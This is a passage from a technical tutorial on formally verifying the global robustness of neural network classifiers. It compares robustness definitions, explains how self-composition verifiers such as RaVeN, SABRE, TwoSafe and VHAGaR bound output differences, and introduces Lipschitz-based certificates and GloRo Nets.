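Suppose the two-input network labels an input "high" only when the output is above 1.1 and "low" only when it is below 0.9. The outputs for any two inputs with opposite labels then differ by more than 0.2, so the inputs are more than 0.1 apart, and the definition holds for ε = 0.1. The remaining 14.5% of the square gets no label.

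This is about half of the 28% that fail local robustness, because the guarantee only rules out a change from one answer to the opposite one. A perturbation can still remove an answer. For example, an input with output 1.15 gets the answer "high", but a change of 0.1 can bring the output down to 0.95, where the network declines to answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the network declines. A bank can pass an application to an employee, but a vehicle in traffic may need an answer immediately.

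### Requiring robustness only where the network is confident

Athavale and colleagues left the classes alone and limited the requirement to confident answers. Confidence is the highest class probability after the softmax function, which turns scores s1, s2, … into probabilities by dividing each exponential e^(si) by the sum of all of them. With two classes and a margin of m, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The 2024 definition is:

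for all x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and the confidence at x is above τ, then x and x′ have the same class.

This version is asymmetric because only x has to be confident. It allows class boundaries as long as the network is unsure near them. Unlike verifying a test set, proving this property also covers new inputs. A system can compute the network's confidence on each new input, and if it is above τ, the answer is robust and needs no further verification.

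Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, argue that this is often stricter than necessary. In their example, a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence but, after a few pixels change, as a cat with 60% confidence. If the system rejects answers below 80% confidence, the wrong answer does no harm. Their symmetric version therefore requires x and x′ to get the same class only if the confidence is above τ at both.

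Their proof that the two versions differ uses a network with one real input x and the scores (x, 0). The class changes at x = 0, and the confidence is above τ = 0.75 when x is more than ln 3 ≈ 1.1 away from 0. Confident inputs with opposite classes are therefore more than 2·ln 3 ≈ 2.2 apart, so the symmetric version holds for ε = 1.5. The asymmetric version fails for the same ε because x = 1.1 has a confidence just above τ, and x = −0.4, which is 1.5 away, belongs to the other class with a confidence of about 0.6.

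The asymmetric version always implies the symmetric one for the same ε and τ. On a convex domain, it also implies the symmetric one for 2ε, because if two confident inputs with different classes were at most 2ε apart, their midpoint would be within ε of both and would need to have both classes.

A classifier satisfies the symmetric version exactly when it would satisfy the "no answer" definition if it declined to answer whenever its confidence was τ or lower. The symmetric version therefore suits systems that reject unsure answers. In a system that acts on every answer, it allows a small change to turn a confident, correct answer into a wrong one, which robustness is supposed to exclude.

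The difference affects what verifiers can prove. One of the networks in the 2026 paper recognises human activities, such as walking, from 561 sensor values. For ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.9, the verifier proved the symmetric version but reached no verdict on the asymmetric one, which may still hold. At τ = 0.6, it found a counterexample to the symmetric version, and the same counterexample refutes the asymmetric one.

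### Measuring the margin that robustness requires

All these definitions require someone to choose a threshold before verification starts. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead compute the threshold from the network. Their minimal globally robust bound is the threshold described in the previous section, the smallest margin that protects every input of a given class from a given perturbation. In the two-input network with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 for both classes, apart from ties at the threshold. For the network with the steep section, the bound is 0.1, whereas the output limit gave 10. The bound is smaller because it depends only on inputs that can change class.

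The perturbation can be a small change to every pixel, a rotation, a shift, a change in brightness or a dark square that covers part of the image. The definition also has a targeted version, for developers who would accept the classifier labelling a perturbed image of a dog as a cat but not as a truck.

The bound describes how robust a network is without setting a threshold for what is robust enough. It means little until we compare it with the margins that occur. For a small MNIST network with adversarial training and ε = 0.1, averaged over pairs of digits, the bound was 80 to 81% of the largest margin that any input can produce. The dataset's own images reached at most 73%, so the guarantee typically covers none of them. With ε = 0.05, the bound fell to between 57 and 58%, and some of the images had margins above it.

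A threshold on the margin is equivalent to a threshold on the confidence only when there are two classes. A margin of 2 then always corresponds to a confidence of 88%. With 100 classes, if the best score is 2 and all others are 0, the margin is still 2 but the confidence is only 7%.

### Changing which inputs count

The definitions so far cover every point in the domain, including images that look like static. *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) defines robustness only over realistic images. It uses a separate generative model for each class, which is a network that turns random numbers, called noise, into images of that class. A classifier is robust under this definition if, for every class c and with probability at least 1 − p over the noise z, it answers c for all images that the generator for c produces from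 noise within ε of z.

This definition perturbs the noise rather than the pixels, so the altered image is, for example, a slightly different handwritten 8. Unlike the previous definitions, it also requires the classifier to output the correct class. It avoids the impossibility argument because the classifier only has to give the same answer for images of the same class. If the generators for 3 and 8 never produce the same image, the classifier's answer can change between the two sets of images.

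However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the generators. Fijalkow and Gupta assume that the generators produce varied and almost always realistic images, and that similar noise produces similar images. To test realism, they showed 100 generated digits to five people, who identified 96 of them correctly. The other four were unrecognisable or misidentified, so it would make little sense to require a classifier to be right on every generated image.

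Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two generators on separate halves of a larger dataset and obtained nearly the same results with both. This suggests that the choice of generator matters little, but another of their experiments suggests that it can matter. Their smallest classifier was correct on 99.79% of the test images and 98.89% of the images from an ordinary generator, but only 92.82% when the generator's training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. These results measure correctness without any perturbation. Checking the full definition would have required tens of thousands of local robustness checks, which was infeasible at the time, so they searched for counterexamples instead and found some.

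Wang and colleagues also count averages of local robustness over a dataset as a form of global robustness. The previous section described the limits of these averages. An average of the maximal safe radius can also be well above ε when some inputs aren't robust at that ε. The radii of 0.4 and 0.05 from the first section average 0.225, more than twice ε = 0.1, although the input with radius 0.05 isn't robust at that ε.

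The table shows what each definition gives up and how the two-input network fares under it with ε = 0.1:

| Definition | Requirement | What it gives up | Two-input network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious definition | Inputs within ε have the same class | Nothing | Fails |
| Bounded output change | Scores change by less than δ | Any direct statement about classes | Holds for δ above 0.2 |
| "No answer" class | Inputs within ε never get two different answers | Answers near a boundary | Holds if it declines from 0.9 to 1.1 |
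| Asymmetric confidence | No change of class from an input with confidence above τ | Robustness of unsure answers | Holds for τ of 0.55 or more |
| Symmetric confidence | No change of class between two inputs with confidence above τ | Also protection against a change to an unsure answer | Holds for τ of 0.525 or more |
| Minimal globally robust bound | Smallest margin above which no class changes | A pass mark | 0.2 |
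| Generative model | Correct class for nearby noise, with probability 1 − p | Certainty, and inputs the generator doesn't produce | Depends on the generator |
| Average over data | Share of a dataset that is locally robust | Inputs outside the dataset | 72% of uniformly random inputs |

### Guarantees about no inputs

A confidence-based property holds trivially if no input reaches the confidence threshold. For example, the two-input network's margin is never more than 1, so its confidence is never more than 73%. At τ = 0.75 it therefore satisfies both confidence-based versions for every ε, even ε = 1, where every pair of inputs in the square counts as close.

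Multiplying both of the network's scores by 10 leaves every input's class unchanged but makes the margins ten times as large. The input (0.58, 0.2) now has a confidence of 83%, and (0.48, 0.2) is in the other class, so the asymmetric version fails at τ = 0.75 and ε = 0.1. Two networks that make identical decisions can therefore get opposite results. A threshold is informative only alongside the network's typical confidence. The percentages for the minimal globally robust bound avoid this problem, because multiplying the scores changes the bound and the largest margin by the same factor.

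The problem also seems to occur in published results. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues reported that a network for credit decisions is robust "for all input distances" once its confidence is at least 0.75. Taken literally, this means that any input with that confidence must have the same class as every other input in the domain. But the verifier found counterexamples at lower thresholds, so the network must output both classes. The guarantee therefore applies to no inputs, because none can have a confidence of 0.75 or more.

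They answer the general objection by saying that an accurate but unsure network is undesirable anyway. Such a network is miscalibrated, meaning its confidence does not match how often it is right, and a separate field of research works on correcting this. This is reasonable advice for developers, but an empty guarantee is still uninformative. Calibration also describes averages over data, whereas the property concerns every input in the domain.

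A more direct remedy is to look for a witness, an input that reaches the threshold. The symmetric version requires witnesses from at least two classes, because if only one class ever reaches τ, there are no confident opposite answers to compare and the property holds automatically. In the 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues ran a quick check for witnesses and found them for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system. They acknowledge that their proofs for that network, at thresholds up to 0.99, may therefore hold only because no input reaches the threshold. These proofs also covered only a limited box of input values, so "global" there means all pairs of inputs within that box.

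### Confidence on meaningless inputs

A network can also have the opposite problem and be confident on inputs unlike any in its training data. With the scores (x, 0), the confidence at x = 10 is 99.995%, whether or not the training data contained a similar input. No confidence-based definition requires a network to have low confidence on noise. If the network confidently classifies a noise image as a 3, the definition only requires it to do the same for similar noise.

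Margins measured by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen suggest that this matters in practice. For one convolutional MNIST network, the dataset's images reached on average at most 30% of the largest possible margin. Some other input therefore produces a margin more than three times as large as any real digit of the same class. Such inputs can raise the minimal globally robust bound. For this network and ε = 0.1, the bound was between 49 and 59% of the largest possible margin, well above the margins of the real digits.

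They reply that including meaningless inputs is safe, because a property that holds for all inputs above the threshold also holds for all the meaningful ones. This argument works for proofs but not for counterexamples, which may consist of two noise images that no camera would produce. Such pairs alone may also make a bound too high for real images. The definition based on generative models avoids these false alarms, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can submit noise.

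Misplaced confidence is not limited to noise. Athavale and colleagues checked the fairness of a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, that was right in 74% of cases. The verifier found an input that the network classified with 96.9% confidence, even though changing the ethnicity changed its answer. They proved fairness only for confidence above 99.9%.

### Stable but wrong

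Suppose we swap the labels of the two-input network, so that it outputs "low" where it used to output "high" and vice versa. If almost all its outputs were right before, almost all would now be wrong, but its result would not change under any definition that only compares pairs of inputs. Only the definition based on generative models would give a different result, because it specifies the correct class.

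Defenders of global robustness don't claim that it replaces accuracy. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* measures progress by the share of test inputs that a network classifies both correctly and robustly. The two requirements also support each other. If a network correctly classifies an input with confidence above τ, the asymmetric property guarantees the same answer for every input within ε of it, and that answer is correct as long as the true class doesn't change there. Accuracy tests can measure how often confident answers are right, while the proof covers small changes to the inputs.

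## How a property of all input pairs is verified

The verifiers in the first section prove statements about one run of a network, but global robustness concerns two runs. Researchers therefore use self-composition, a technique from program verification. They place two copies of the network side by side, with the same weights but separate inputs x and x′, and treat them as one combined network. One run of the combined network corresponds to two runs of the original. For the two-input network, the combined network has four inputs (x1, x2, x1′ and x2′) and two outputs (y and y′).

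The specification then has the usual precondition and postcondition. The precondition requires all four inputs to lie between 0 and 1, with x1 within ε of x1′ and x2 within ε of x2′. The postcondition depends on the definition of global robustness. If the definition limits the change in output, the postcondition is |y − y′| < δ. In the symmetric confidence-based version, the two copies must give the same answer whenever both have confidence above τ. Any verifier that accepts linear constraints between inputs can work on such a query.

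### Why the combined query is so hard

Self-composition doubles the number of ReLU units, which squares the number of possible combinations of active and inactive units. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 units, the number of combinations grows from 91 digits to 181.

The query also covers a much larger region. In the two-input network, h2 is unstable over the whole square, and the combined network contains it twice. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, measured the effect of region size on two copies of a network, with 2,068 ReLUs in total. On average, 17 of these units were unstable when an eighth of the inputs could vary, and 406 were unstable when all inputs could vary. Their image problems covered only a small box around one image, and a larger region can only make more units unstable.

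Bounding each copy separately doesn't help much, because it ignores how close the inputs are to each other. On the whole square, interval arithmetic gives both y and y′ the range [0, 3]. Subtracting one range from the other shows only that the outputs differ by at most 3, whatever ε is. For ε = 0.1, the largest possible difference is actually 0.2.

### Following the difference through the network

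A verifier can instead track the difference between the two copies directly through the network. Let Δ be a value in the first copy minus the corresponding value in the second. For ε = 0.1, Δx1 and Δx2 each lie in [−0.1, 0.1]. The copies share weights and biases, so the biases cancel and only the weights act on the difference. The sum x1 + x2 therefore differs by at most 0.2 between the copies, and so does x1 − x2.

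A ReLU never enlarges the difference between two inputs. If a unit's input z changes by Δz, its output changes by Δz if the unit is active in both copies, by 0 if it is inactive in both, and by an amount between 0 and Δz if it is active in only one. So h1 and h2 each differ by at most 0.2, and their sum y differs by at most 0.4, a bound that takes only a few additions to compute and is tighter than the earlier bound of 3.

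The bound is still twice the true value because h1 changes most when both inputs rise, while h2 changes most when x1 rises and x2 falls. Interval arithmetic allows both at once. Splitting into cases removes this excess:

- If h2 is active in both copies, Δy = 2·Δx1, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2].
- If h2 is inactive in both, Δy = Δx1 + Δx2, which lies in the same range.
- If h2 is active only in the first copy, then Δy = Δx1 + Δx2 + h2. Since x1′ − x2′ is at most 0 in this case, h2 = x1 − x2 is at most Δx1 − Δx2. So Δy is at most 2·Δx1 and at least Δx1 + Δx2, and again lies in [−0.2, 0.2].
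- If h2 is active only in the second copy, the same argument applies with the copies swapped.

The third case works only if the verifier keeps the constraints that come with the split. If it used just the range of h2, [0, 1], the bound on Δy would be 1.2.

### Relaxing the difference and splitting on it

Listing every case is impossible for larger networks, so verifiers relax the difference just as they relax a single unit. RaVeN, which Debangshu Banerjee, Changming Xu and Gagandeep Singh presented in 2024, keeps a range for each unit in each copy and another for the difference between them. As Fukuda and colleagues explain, it uses these ranges to choose a rule for each unit. If a unit is inactive in both copies, its outputs can't differ. If it is active in both, the output difference equals the input difference. If it is active in only one, the output difference is the active copy's output,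 negated if that copy is the second.

When a unit is unstable in both copies and Δz can have either sign, RaVeN bounds the output difference Δh by two straight lines. If Δz lies between l and u, then

l·(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u·(Δz − l)/(u − l).

For h2 in the example, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so Δh2 is at most 0.5·Δz + 0.1. The unit h1 is stable, so Δh1 is exactly Δx1 + Δx2. Together they give Δy ≤ 1.5·Δx1 + 0.5·Δx2 + 0.1, which is at most 0.3. By symmetry, Δy is at least −0.3.

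These lines help because their error shrinks with ε. In the first section, the relaxation of h2 over the whole square had an error of up to 0.5 because the unit's input ranged from −1 to 1. The relaxation of the difference has an error of at most 0.1, which would fall to at most 0.01 for ε = 0.01, even though the domain is just as large.

Fukuda and colleagues' tool SABRE adds branch and bound. It splits on the sign of Δz, whereas ordinary branch and bound would split on whether a unit is active in one of the copies. If Δz is positive or zero, Δh lies between 0 and Δz, and if Δz is negative, Δh lies between Δz and 0. For h2, the first case gives Δy ≤ (Δx1 + Δx2) + (Δx1 − Δx2) = 2·Δx1 ≤ 0.2 and Δy ≥ Δx1 + Δx2 ≥ −0.2. The second case is symmetric, so a single split gives the exact answer. Splitting on whether h2 is active in the first copy would still leave a bound of 0.3 in one direction.

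The table shows what each bound is worth for the symmetric confidence-based definition. The thresholds are rounded up.

| Method | Bound on the output difference | Symmetric version proved for τ of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 3 | 0.732 |
| Differences as intervals | 0.4 | 0.550 |
| Differences with RaVeN's lines | 0.3 | 0.538 |
| One split on the difference | 0.2 (exact) | 0.525 |

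The network's confidence never exceeds 73.1%, so the guarantee in the top row applies to no inputs. An imprecise method may therefore be able to prove only such empty guarantees, even when the network satisfies a useful one.

SABRE must also choose which unit to split. It calculates its bounds with linear programs, which maximise or minimise a linear formula under linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a related program whose solutions bound those of the original. In SABRE's dual, the bound is a sum with separate terms for each unit. SABRE can therefore use these terms to estimate how much splitting each unit would help, without solving a new program for each one.

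SABRE is incomplete because it splits only on differences. For example, y = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) equals x − 0.5, so y rises by 0.1 when x does. But from the rise in x alone, SABRE can derive only that the first ReLU rises by between 0 and 0.1 and the second falls by between 0 and 0.1, so y may rise by as much as 0.2. Splitting further on the sign of a difference would not tighten this bound, but splitting on whether each unit is active would.

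Fukuda and colleagues tested which kind of split works better on 817 problems. Each problem was to determine whether one output of a network can change by more than δ. Every method ran RaVeN first and split only if RaVeN failed. Time limits ranged from 7 minutes for ACAS Xu to 2 hours for the hardest image problems. The last column shows results for two ways of choosing which unit to split.

| Networks | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting differences at random | Added by splitting units in one copy |
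|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 230 | 42 | 67 | 44 | 12 or 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 44 | 23 or 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 11 | 6 or 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 8 | 28 or 31 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 33 | 9 | 24 or 23 |
| Total | 817 | 115 | 204 | 116 | 93 or 98 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 problems, or 39%. Overall, splitting on randomly chosen differences did better than splitting on carefully chosen units, but only because of its results on ACAS Xu and the fully connected MNIST network.

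On CIFAR-10, splitting units in one copy did better than SABRE, but the result depended on ε. At 1/256, SABRE added 5 solutions and the other two methods added 16 each. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and the others added 4 each. When ε is small, RaVeN's lines are already tight, so splitting on a difference removes little error. The CIFAR-10 network also had far more unstable units than the other convolutional networks, and splitting on differences does not determine whether those units are active.

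For the image classifiers, each "global" verification problem covered all pairs of inputs only within a box around one image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, no pixel could move more than 12/256 from its original value. A proof therefore does not cover pairs of images elsewhere in the domain.

### How TwoSafe describes a pair of inputs

TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues used in 2026 to test their symmetric definition, covers larger domains. It represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and a list of directions, and contains every point reachable from the centre by moving along each direction by an amount between −1 and 1. In one dimension, 0.5 + 0.5a describes the interval from 0 to 1, where the variable a is the amount. When the formulas for two quantities contain the same variable, the quantities change together, so a zonotope preserves connections that intervals lose.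 Each unstable ReLU adds a new variable to represent the relaxation error.

TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each copy and one for the difference. It builds on VeryDiff, a tool that compares two different networks on the same input. There, the initial difference is simply 0. For global robustness, the zonotopes must start with all pairs of inputs that are at most ε apart, and this is surprisingly hard to write down. Athavale and colleagues discuss several encodings that fail. Here they are for a single input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1:

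| Encoding | x | x′ | x − x′ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared amount | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.1b | Unsound: x and x′ are always equal |
| Separate amounts | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5b | 0.5a − 0.5b | Imprecise: allows differences up to 1 |
| Separate amounts, free difference | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5b | 0.1c | Imprecise: the difference has no connection to x or x′ |
| Added change | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.1b | −0.1b | Imprecise: x′ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1 |
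| Halo | 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b | 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c | 0.05b − 0.05c | Exact |

Adding a change to x can cause false alarms, because the verifier may find a counterexample in which x′ is outside the domain. Replacing 0.5a with 0.4a would keep x′ between 0 and 1, but it would also limit x to values from 0.1 to 0.9, so the verifier would not check inputs near the edges.

The halo encoding divides the permitted change equally between the copies. The shared amount a sets both inputs to the same value between 0.05 and 0.95, and b and c then each shift one input by up to 0.05. For example, a = −1, b = −1 and c = 1 give the pair (0, 0.1). Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the encoding contains all the permitted pairs and no others. TwoSafe encodes each input of the network in this way.

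### Testing confidence and splitting pairs

At the output, TwoSafe has to decide whether both copies can be confident and disagree. Confidence depends on the softmax function, which is not linear, but a linear condition can replace it. With two classes, a margin of m gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and further classes can only lower it. A confidence above τ therefore requires a margin above

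ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

This is 0.4 for τ = 0.6, 2.2 for τ = 0.9 and 4.6 for τ = 0.99. With more than two classes, some inputs satisfy this condition although their confidence is below τ. TwoSafe then checks more pairs than necessary. Its proofs are still sound, but the extra pairs can prevent it from proving a property that holds.

For each ordered pair of different classes j and k, TwoSafe solves a linear program to check whether j can lead by the required margin in the first copy while k does so in the second and the difference between the outputs stays within its computed bounds. If none of the programs has a solution, the network satisfies the symmetric version. For the asymmetric version, TwoSafe sets the required margin in the second copy to 0. A network with six classes needs up to 30 programs.

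If a program does have a solution, TwoSafe runs the network on the corresponding inputs to check whether they are a real counterexample. If they are not, it splits the set of pairs by splitting the range of one of the amounts a, b or c, and tries again. For example, splitting a at 0 gives one set in which both inputs lie between 0 and 0.55 and another in which both lie between 0.45 and 1. These ranges overlap by ε, so every permitted pair belongs to at least one of the sets. Cutting the domain in half at 0.5 and verifying each half separately would be unsound, because the pair (0.45, 0.55) is within the permitted distance of 0.1 but belongs to neither half.

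### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with a two-hour time limit and 32 GB of memory. "Law" predicts whether a law student will pass the bar exam, "LHC" classifies particles from collisions at CERN, and "HAR" is the activity-recognition network from the previous section. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each version. The researchers tried no threshold below 0.6.

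| Network | ReLUs | Inputs | ε | Asymmetric version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 7 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2.0 s) |
| LHC | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

Below these thresholds, TwoSafe mostly ran out of time. On HAR with ε = 0.01, it ran out of memory on the asymmetric version at τ = 0.6 and 0.7. It found only one counterexample in these tests, the one already mentioned on HAR at τ = 0.6.

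Higher confidence thresholds make the property easier to verify because fewer input pairs meet them. For the symmetric version on ACAS Xu, TwoSafe needed 168,798 splits at τ = 0.6 but only 2,838 at τ = 0.99, where the proof took 146 seconds. On HAR, every proof succeeded without splitting.

For the three larger networks, ε was 0.001 or 0.01. HAR's inputs range from −1 to 1, so even 0.01 is only 1/200 of a sensor's range. Larger values of ε are harder to verify, partly because differences can grow from layer to layer. In the two-input network, the difference computed by interval arithmetic doubled in each of the two layers, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4. Ten such layers would multiply it by about a thousand.

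The ACAS Xu proofs cover only a small box within the full domain, and they may apply to no inputs at all. On a scale from −1 to 1, one of the five inputs varies by 0.08 within the box and two others by 0.05.

The comparison method was the group's 2024 verifier, which passes the self-composed network to Marabou, a general tool that succeeded Reluplex. It took about two seconds on Law but ran out of memory every time on HAR. On LHC, it reported false counterexamples because it approximates softmax with straight lines. The approximation error grows with the number of classes and can reach 0.40 for five classes, which is too large for a test at a confidence of 0.9.

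### Searching for the margin with VHAGaR

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also use two copies, but their tool VHAGaR computes a number, the minimal globally robust bound, rather than a yes-or-no answer. This bound is a margin that must guarantee robustness for all inputs of a class, so an optimisation program can't search for it directly. VHAGaR instead finds the largest margin that an input can have if the perturbation can still change its class. In the two-input network with ε = 0.1, one input with this largest margin, 0.2, is (0.6, 0.2). Moving it to (0.5, 0.2) lowers the output to exactly 1.

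VHAGaR writes this question as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU in each copy gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

These constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0, so they describe the ReLU exactly. As a standard solver searches, it keeps a proven upper bound and a lower bound from the best pair found so far, so one can stop it at any time and still have an interval that contains the answer.

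The solver alone would be slow, so VHAGaR first looks for dependencies between the copies. Suppose the perturbation blackens one pixel. A unit in the first layer that isn't connected to this pixel has the same value in both copies, so one 0-or-1 variable can replace two. If a unit is connected to the pixel with a positive weight, its value can only fall, so the solver can skip every case in which the unit is active only after the change. VHAGaR propagates these relations from layer to layer. Where this doesn't establish a relation, it may solve smaller optimisation problems to check whether a unit's value in one copy is always at least as high as in the other.

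VHAGaR also attacks the network to give the solver a good starting point. The attack starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins and adjusts both the inputs and the perturbations, whereas an ordinary attack looks for a change that alters the class of a single input. It tries to raise the inputs' margins while ensuring that the perturbations still change their class. The highest margin it finds becomes the initial lower limit, which lets the solver discard every case that can't beat it. If a unit is active, or inactive, in more than 95% of the successful inputs, VHAGaR gives the solver this as a hint about where to search first. A wrong hint slows the search but doesn't affect soundness.

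With a time limit of three hours, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, apparently in the units of the network's scores. Marabou's upper bounds were useless, because in the main results every one was above the largest margin that any input can produce. However, Marabou answers yes-or-no questions, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had to extend it with a binary search to obtain a bound. The comparison therefore shows that a general verifier handles this problem poorly, and the 80-fold difference shouldn't be read as VHAGaR's advantage over a tool built for the same purpose.

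With the dependencies and the attack, VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times as fast as the mixed-integer program alone. But this average over six perturbations mostly reflects two of them, with speedups of 200 and 257. Those two blacken or alter a few pixels in the centre of the image, so many units keep the same value in both copies. For the other four, which change the brightness or shift the image, VHAGaR was only two to five times as fast. The test did not include a change of up to ε in every pixel. Such a change can raise some pixels and lower others, so it doesn't determine which copy has the higher value.

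These are the main results for that perturbation with ε = 0.05. The interval for the bound is a percentage of the largest possible margin, and the time is an average over pairs of an original class and a target class:

| Network | Units | Interval for the bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 57–58% | 3.9 min |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 550 | 23–44% | 180 min (limit) |
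| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 25% | 4.9 min |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 30–59% | 178 min |

Ten classes give 90 such pairs, so processing them one after another would take VHAGaR more than seven hours even on the larger MNIST network.

### How far global verification has come

In 2017, Katz and colleagues could verify their limit on output change only for networks with a few dozen units. The 2024 method for confidence-based robustness handled up to 15 ReLUs. Two years later, TwoSafe handled 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs, more than 30 times as many ReLUs as the 2024 method.

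Across all definitions, the progress is smaller. VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 units in 2024, with an ε of 1/20 of the input range instead of TwoSafe's 1/200, and Athavale and colleagues didn't compare the two tools. But the two guarantees apply at very different confidence levels. For the larger MNIST network, VHAGaR's threshold is 25% of the largest margin, or about 37, which corresponds to a confidence only about 10^−16 below 1. TwoSafe's proofs apply from confidence thresholds between 0.6 and 0.99. Some of the MNIST images have margins above 37, so VHAGaR's guarantee does cover them, but a system would have to check the margin rather than the confidence, because ordinary computer arithmetic can barely distinguish such a confidence from 1.

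The number of units is also a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. TwoSafe needed 11 seconds for HAR, which has 500 ReLUs, at τ = 0.6, but reached no verdict in two hours on LHC, which has 80. VHAGaR found the exact bound for a network with 2,077 units faster than it could narrow the interval for one with 550. Training may explain part of this. Of TwoSafe's four networks, only HAR was trained with L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and pushes many of them towards zero. Smaller weights also enlarge differences less from layer to layer.

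## Networks built to be globally robust

TwoSafe and VHAGaR must work with a trained network as it is, even if its weights make a proof very hard. Developers can instead train a network so that a short calculation is enough to prove global robustness. They limit how fast its scores can change as the input changes, and the network gives no answer when its top scores are too close together.

The limit is called a Lipschitz constant. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over the input domain.

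### The certificate

Let K be a number such that, when the input moves by a distance d, the difference between any two class scores changes by at most K·d. Suppose the network answers with class i at input x, and the margin there is m. Class i then leads every other class by at least m. At any input within ε of x, each of these leads is still at least m − K·ε. So if

m > K·ε,

no other class can catch up, and the answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood. Once K is known, this test takes one run of the network, one subtraction and one comparison. It also works if K is larger than the true constant, but it then certifies fewer inputs.

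Sometimes only a constant L for the whole list of scores is available. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows how to bound K using L. For Euclidean (straight-line) distance, K is at most √2·L, because one score can rise while the other falls. If distance means the largest change in any entry, K is at most 2·L.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so developers usually bound it by multiplying the norms of the layers. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in its input. ReLU units never enlarge a difference, so they contribute a factor of 1.

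The previous section showed that each of the two layers in the two-input network can double a difference, with distance measured as the largest change in any input. Both layers therefore have norm 2, so K = 2 × 2 = 4. At ε = 0.1, the test certifies the 48% of the square where the output is more than 0.4 from the threshold of 1. The true constant is 2, which would certify 72%. The product is too large because, like interval arithmetic, it allows both hidden units to change by the maximum at once.

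For Euclidean distance, the product is exact for this network. The first layer turns a change (d1, d2) into (d1 + d2, d1 − d2), which is always √2 times as long. The second layer stretches a change by at most √2, so the product is 2, which is also the true constant. Multiplying norms overestimates K when the changes that one layer stretches most are not the ones that the next layer stretches most. This can't happen after a layer that stretches all changes equally. Orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, are important in the newer networks below. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* reports that the product is loose for the largest-change distance, and uses Euclidean distance instead. All the accuracy figures in this section are also for Euclidean distance.

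### Training with a "no answer" class

Ordinary training doesn't keep K small. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard network classifies a CIFAR-10 photograph with a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to 0 within a distance of about 0.07.

Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson designed GloRo Nets to solve this problem. A GloRo Net has an extra class, "no answer", whose score is the highest that any competing class could reach relative to the leading one. With a single K, this is the runner-up's score plus K·ε. In the two-input network with K = 4 and ε = 0.1, "no answer" scores 1.4 whenever "high" leads. The input (0.9, 0.2) has an output of 1.8, so it gets the answer "high", but (0.6, 0.2) has an output of 1.2, so it gets "no answer".

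No image in the training data is labelled "no answer", so the ordinary training objective penalises the network for withholding an answer as well as for giving a wrong one. Training can reduce the penalty by widening the margins or lowering K. Multiplying all the scores by 10 does not help, because K also becomes ten times as large.

Every answer that passes this test is locally robust at ε. The "no answer" definition of global robustness only rules out two different answers for inputs within ε of each other, so running the test with ε/2 is enough to satisfy it.

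*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* proves that a single K for the whole domain is sufficient in principle, even though it has to allow for the steepest part of the network. A local constant, valid only near one input, can be much smaller, but a system would have to compute it again for every input. The proof starts with a finite set of inputs that some classifier certifies with local constants, and builds a new classifier that certifies the same set with one global constant. Any two of these inputs with different classes must be more than 2ε apart, so the new classifier can put its boundary halfway between them and use the distance to that boundary as its score. This score changes at the same rate everywhere, so a local constant would be no smaller than the global one. However, the proof doesn't show that training will find such a classifier, or that the product of its layer norms will be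 close to its true constant.

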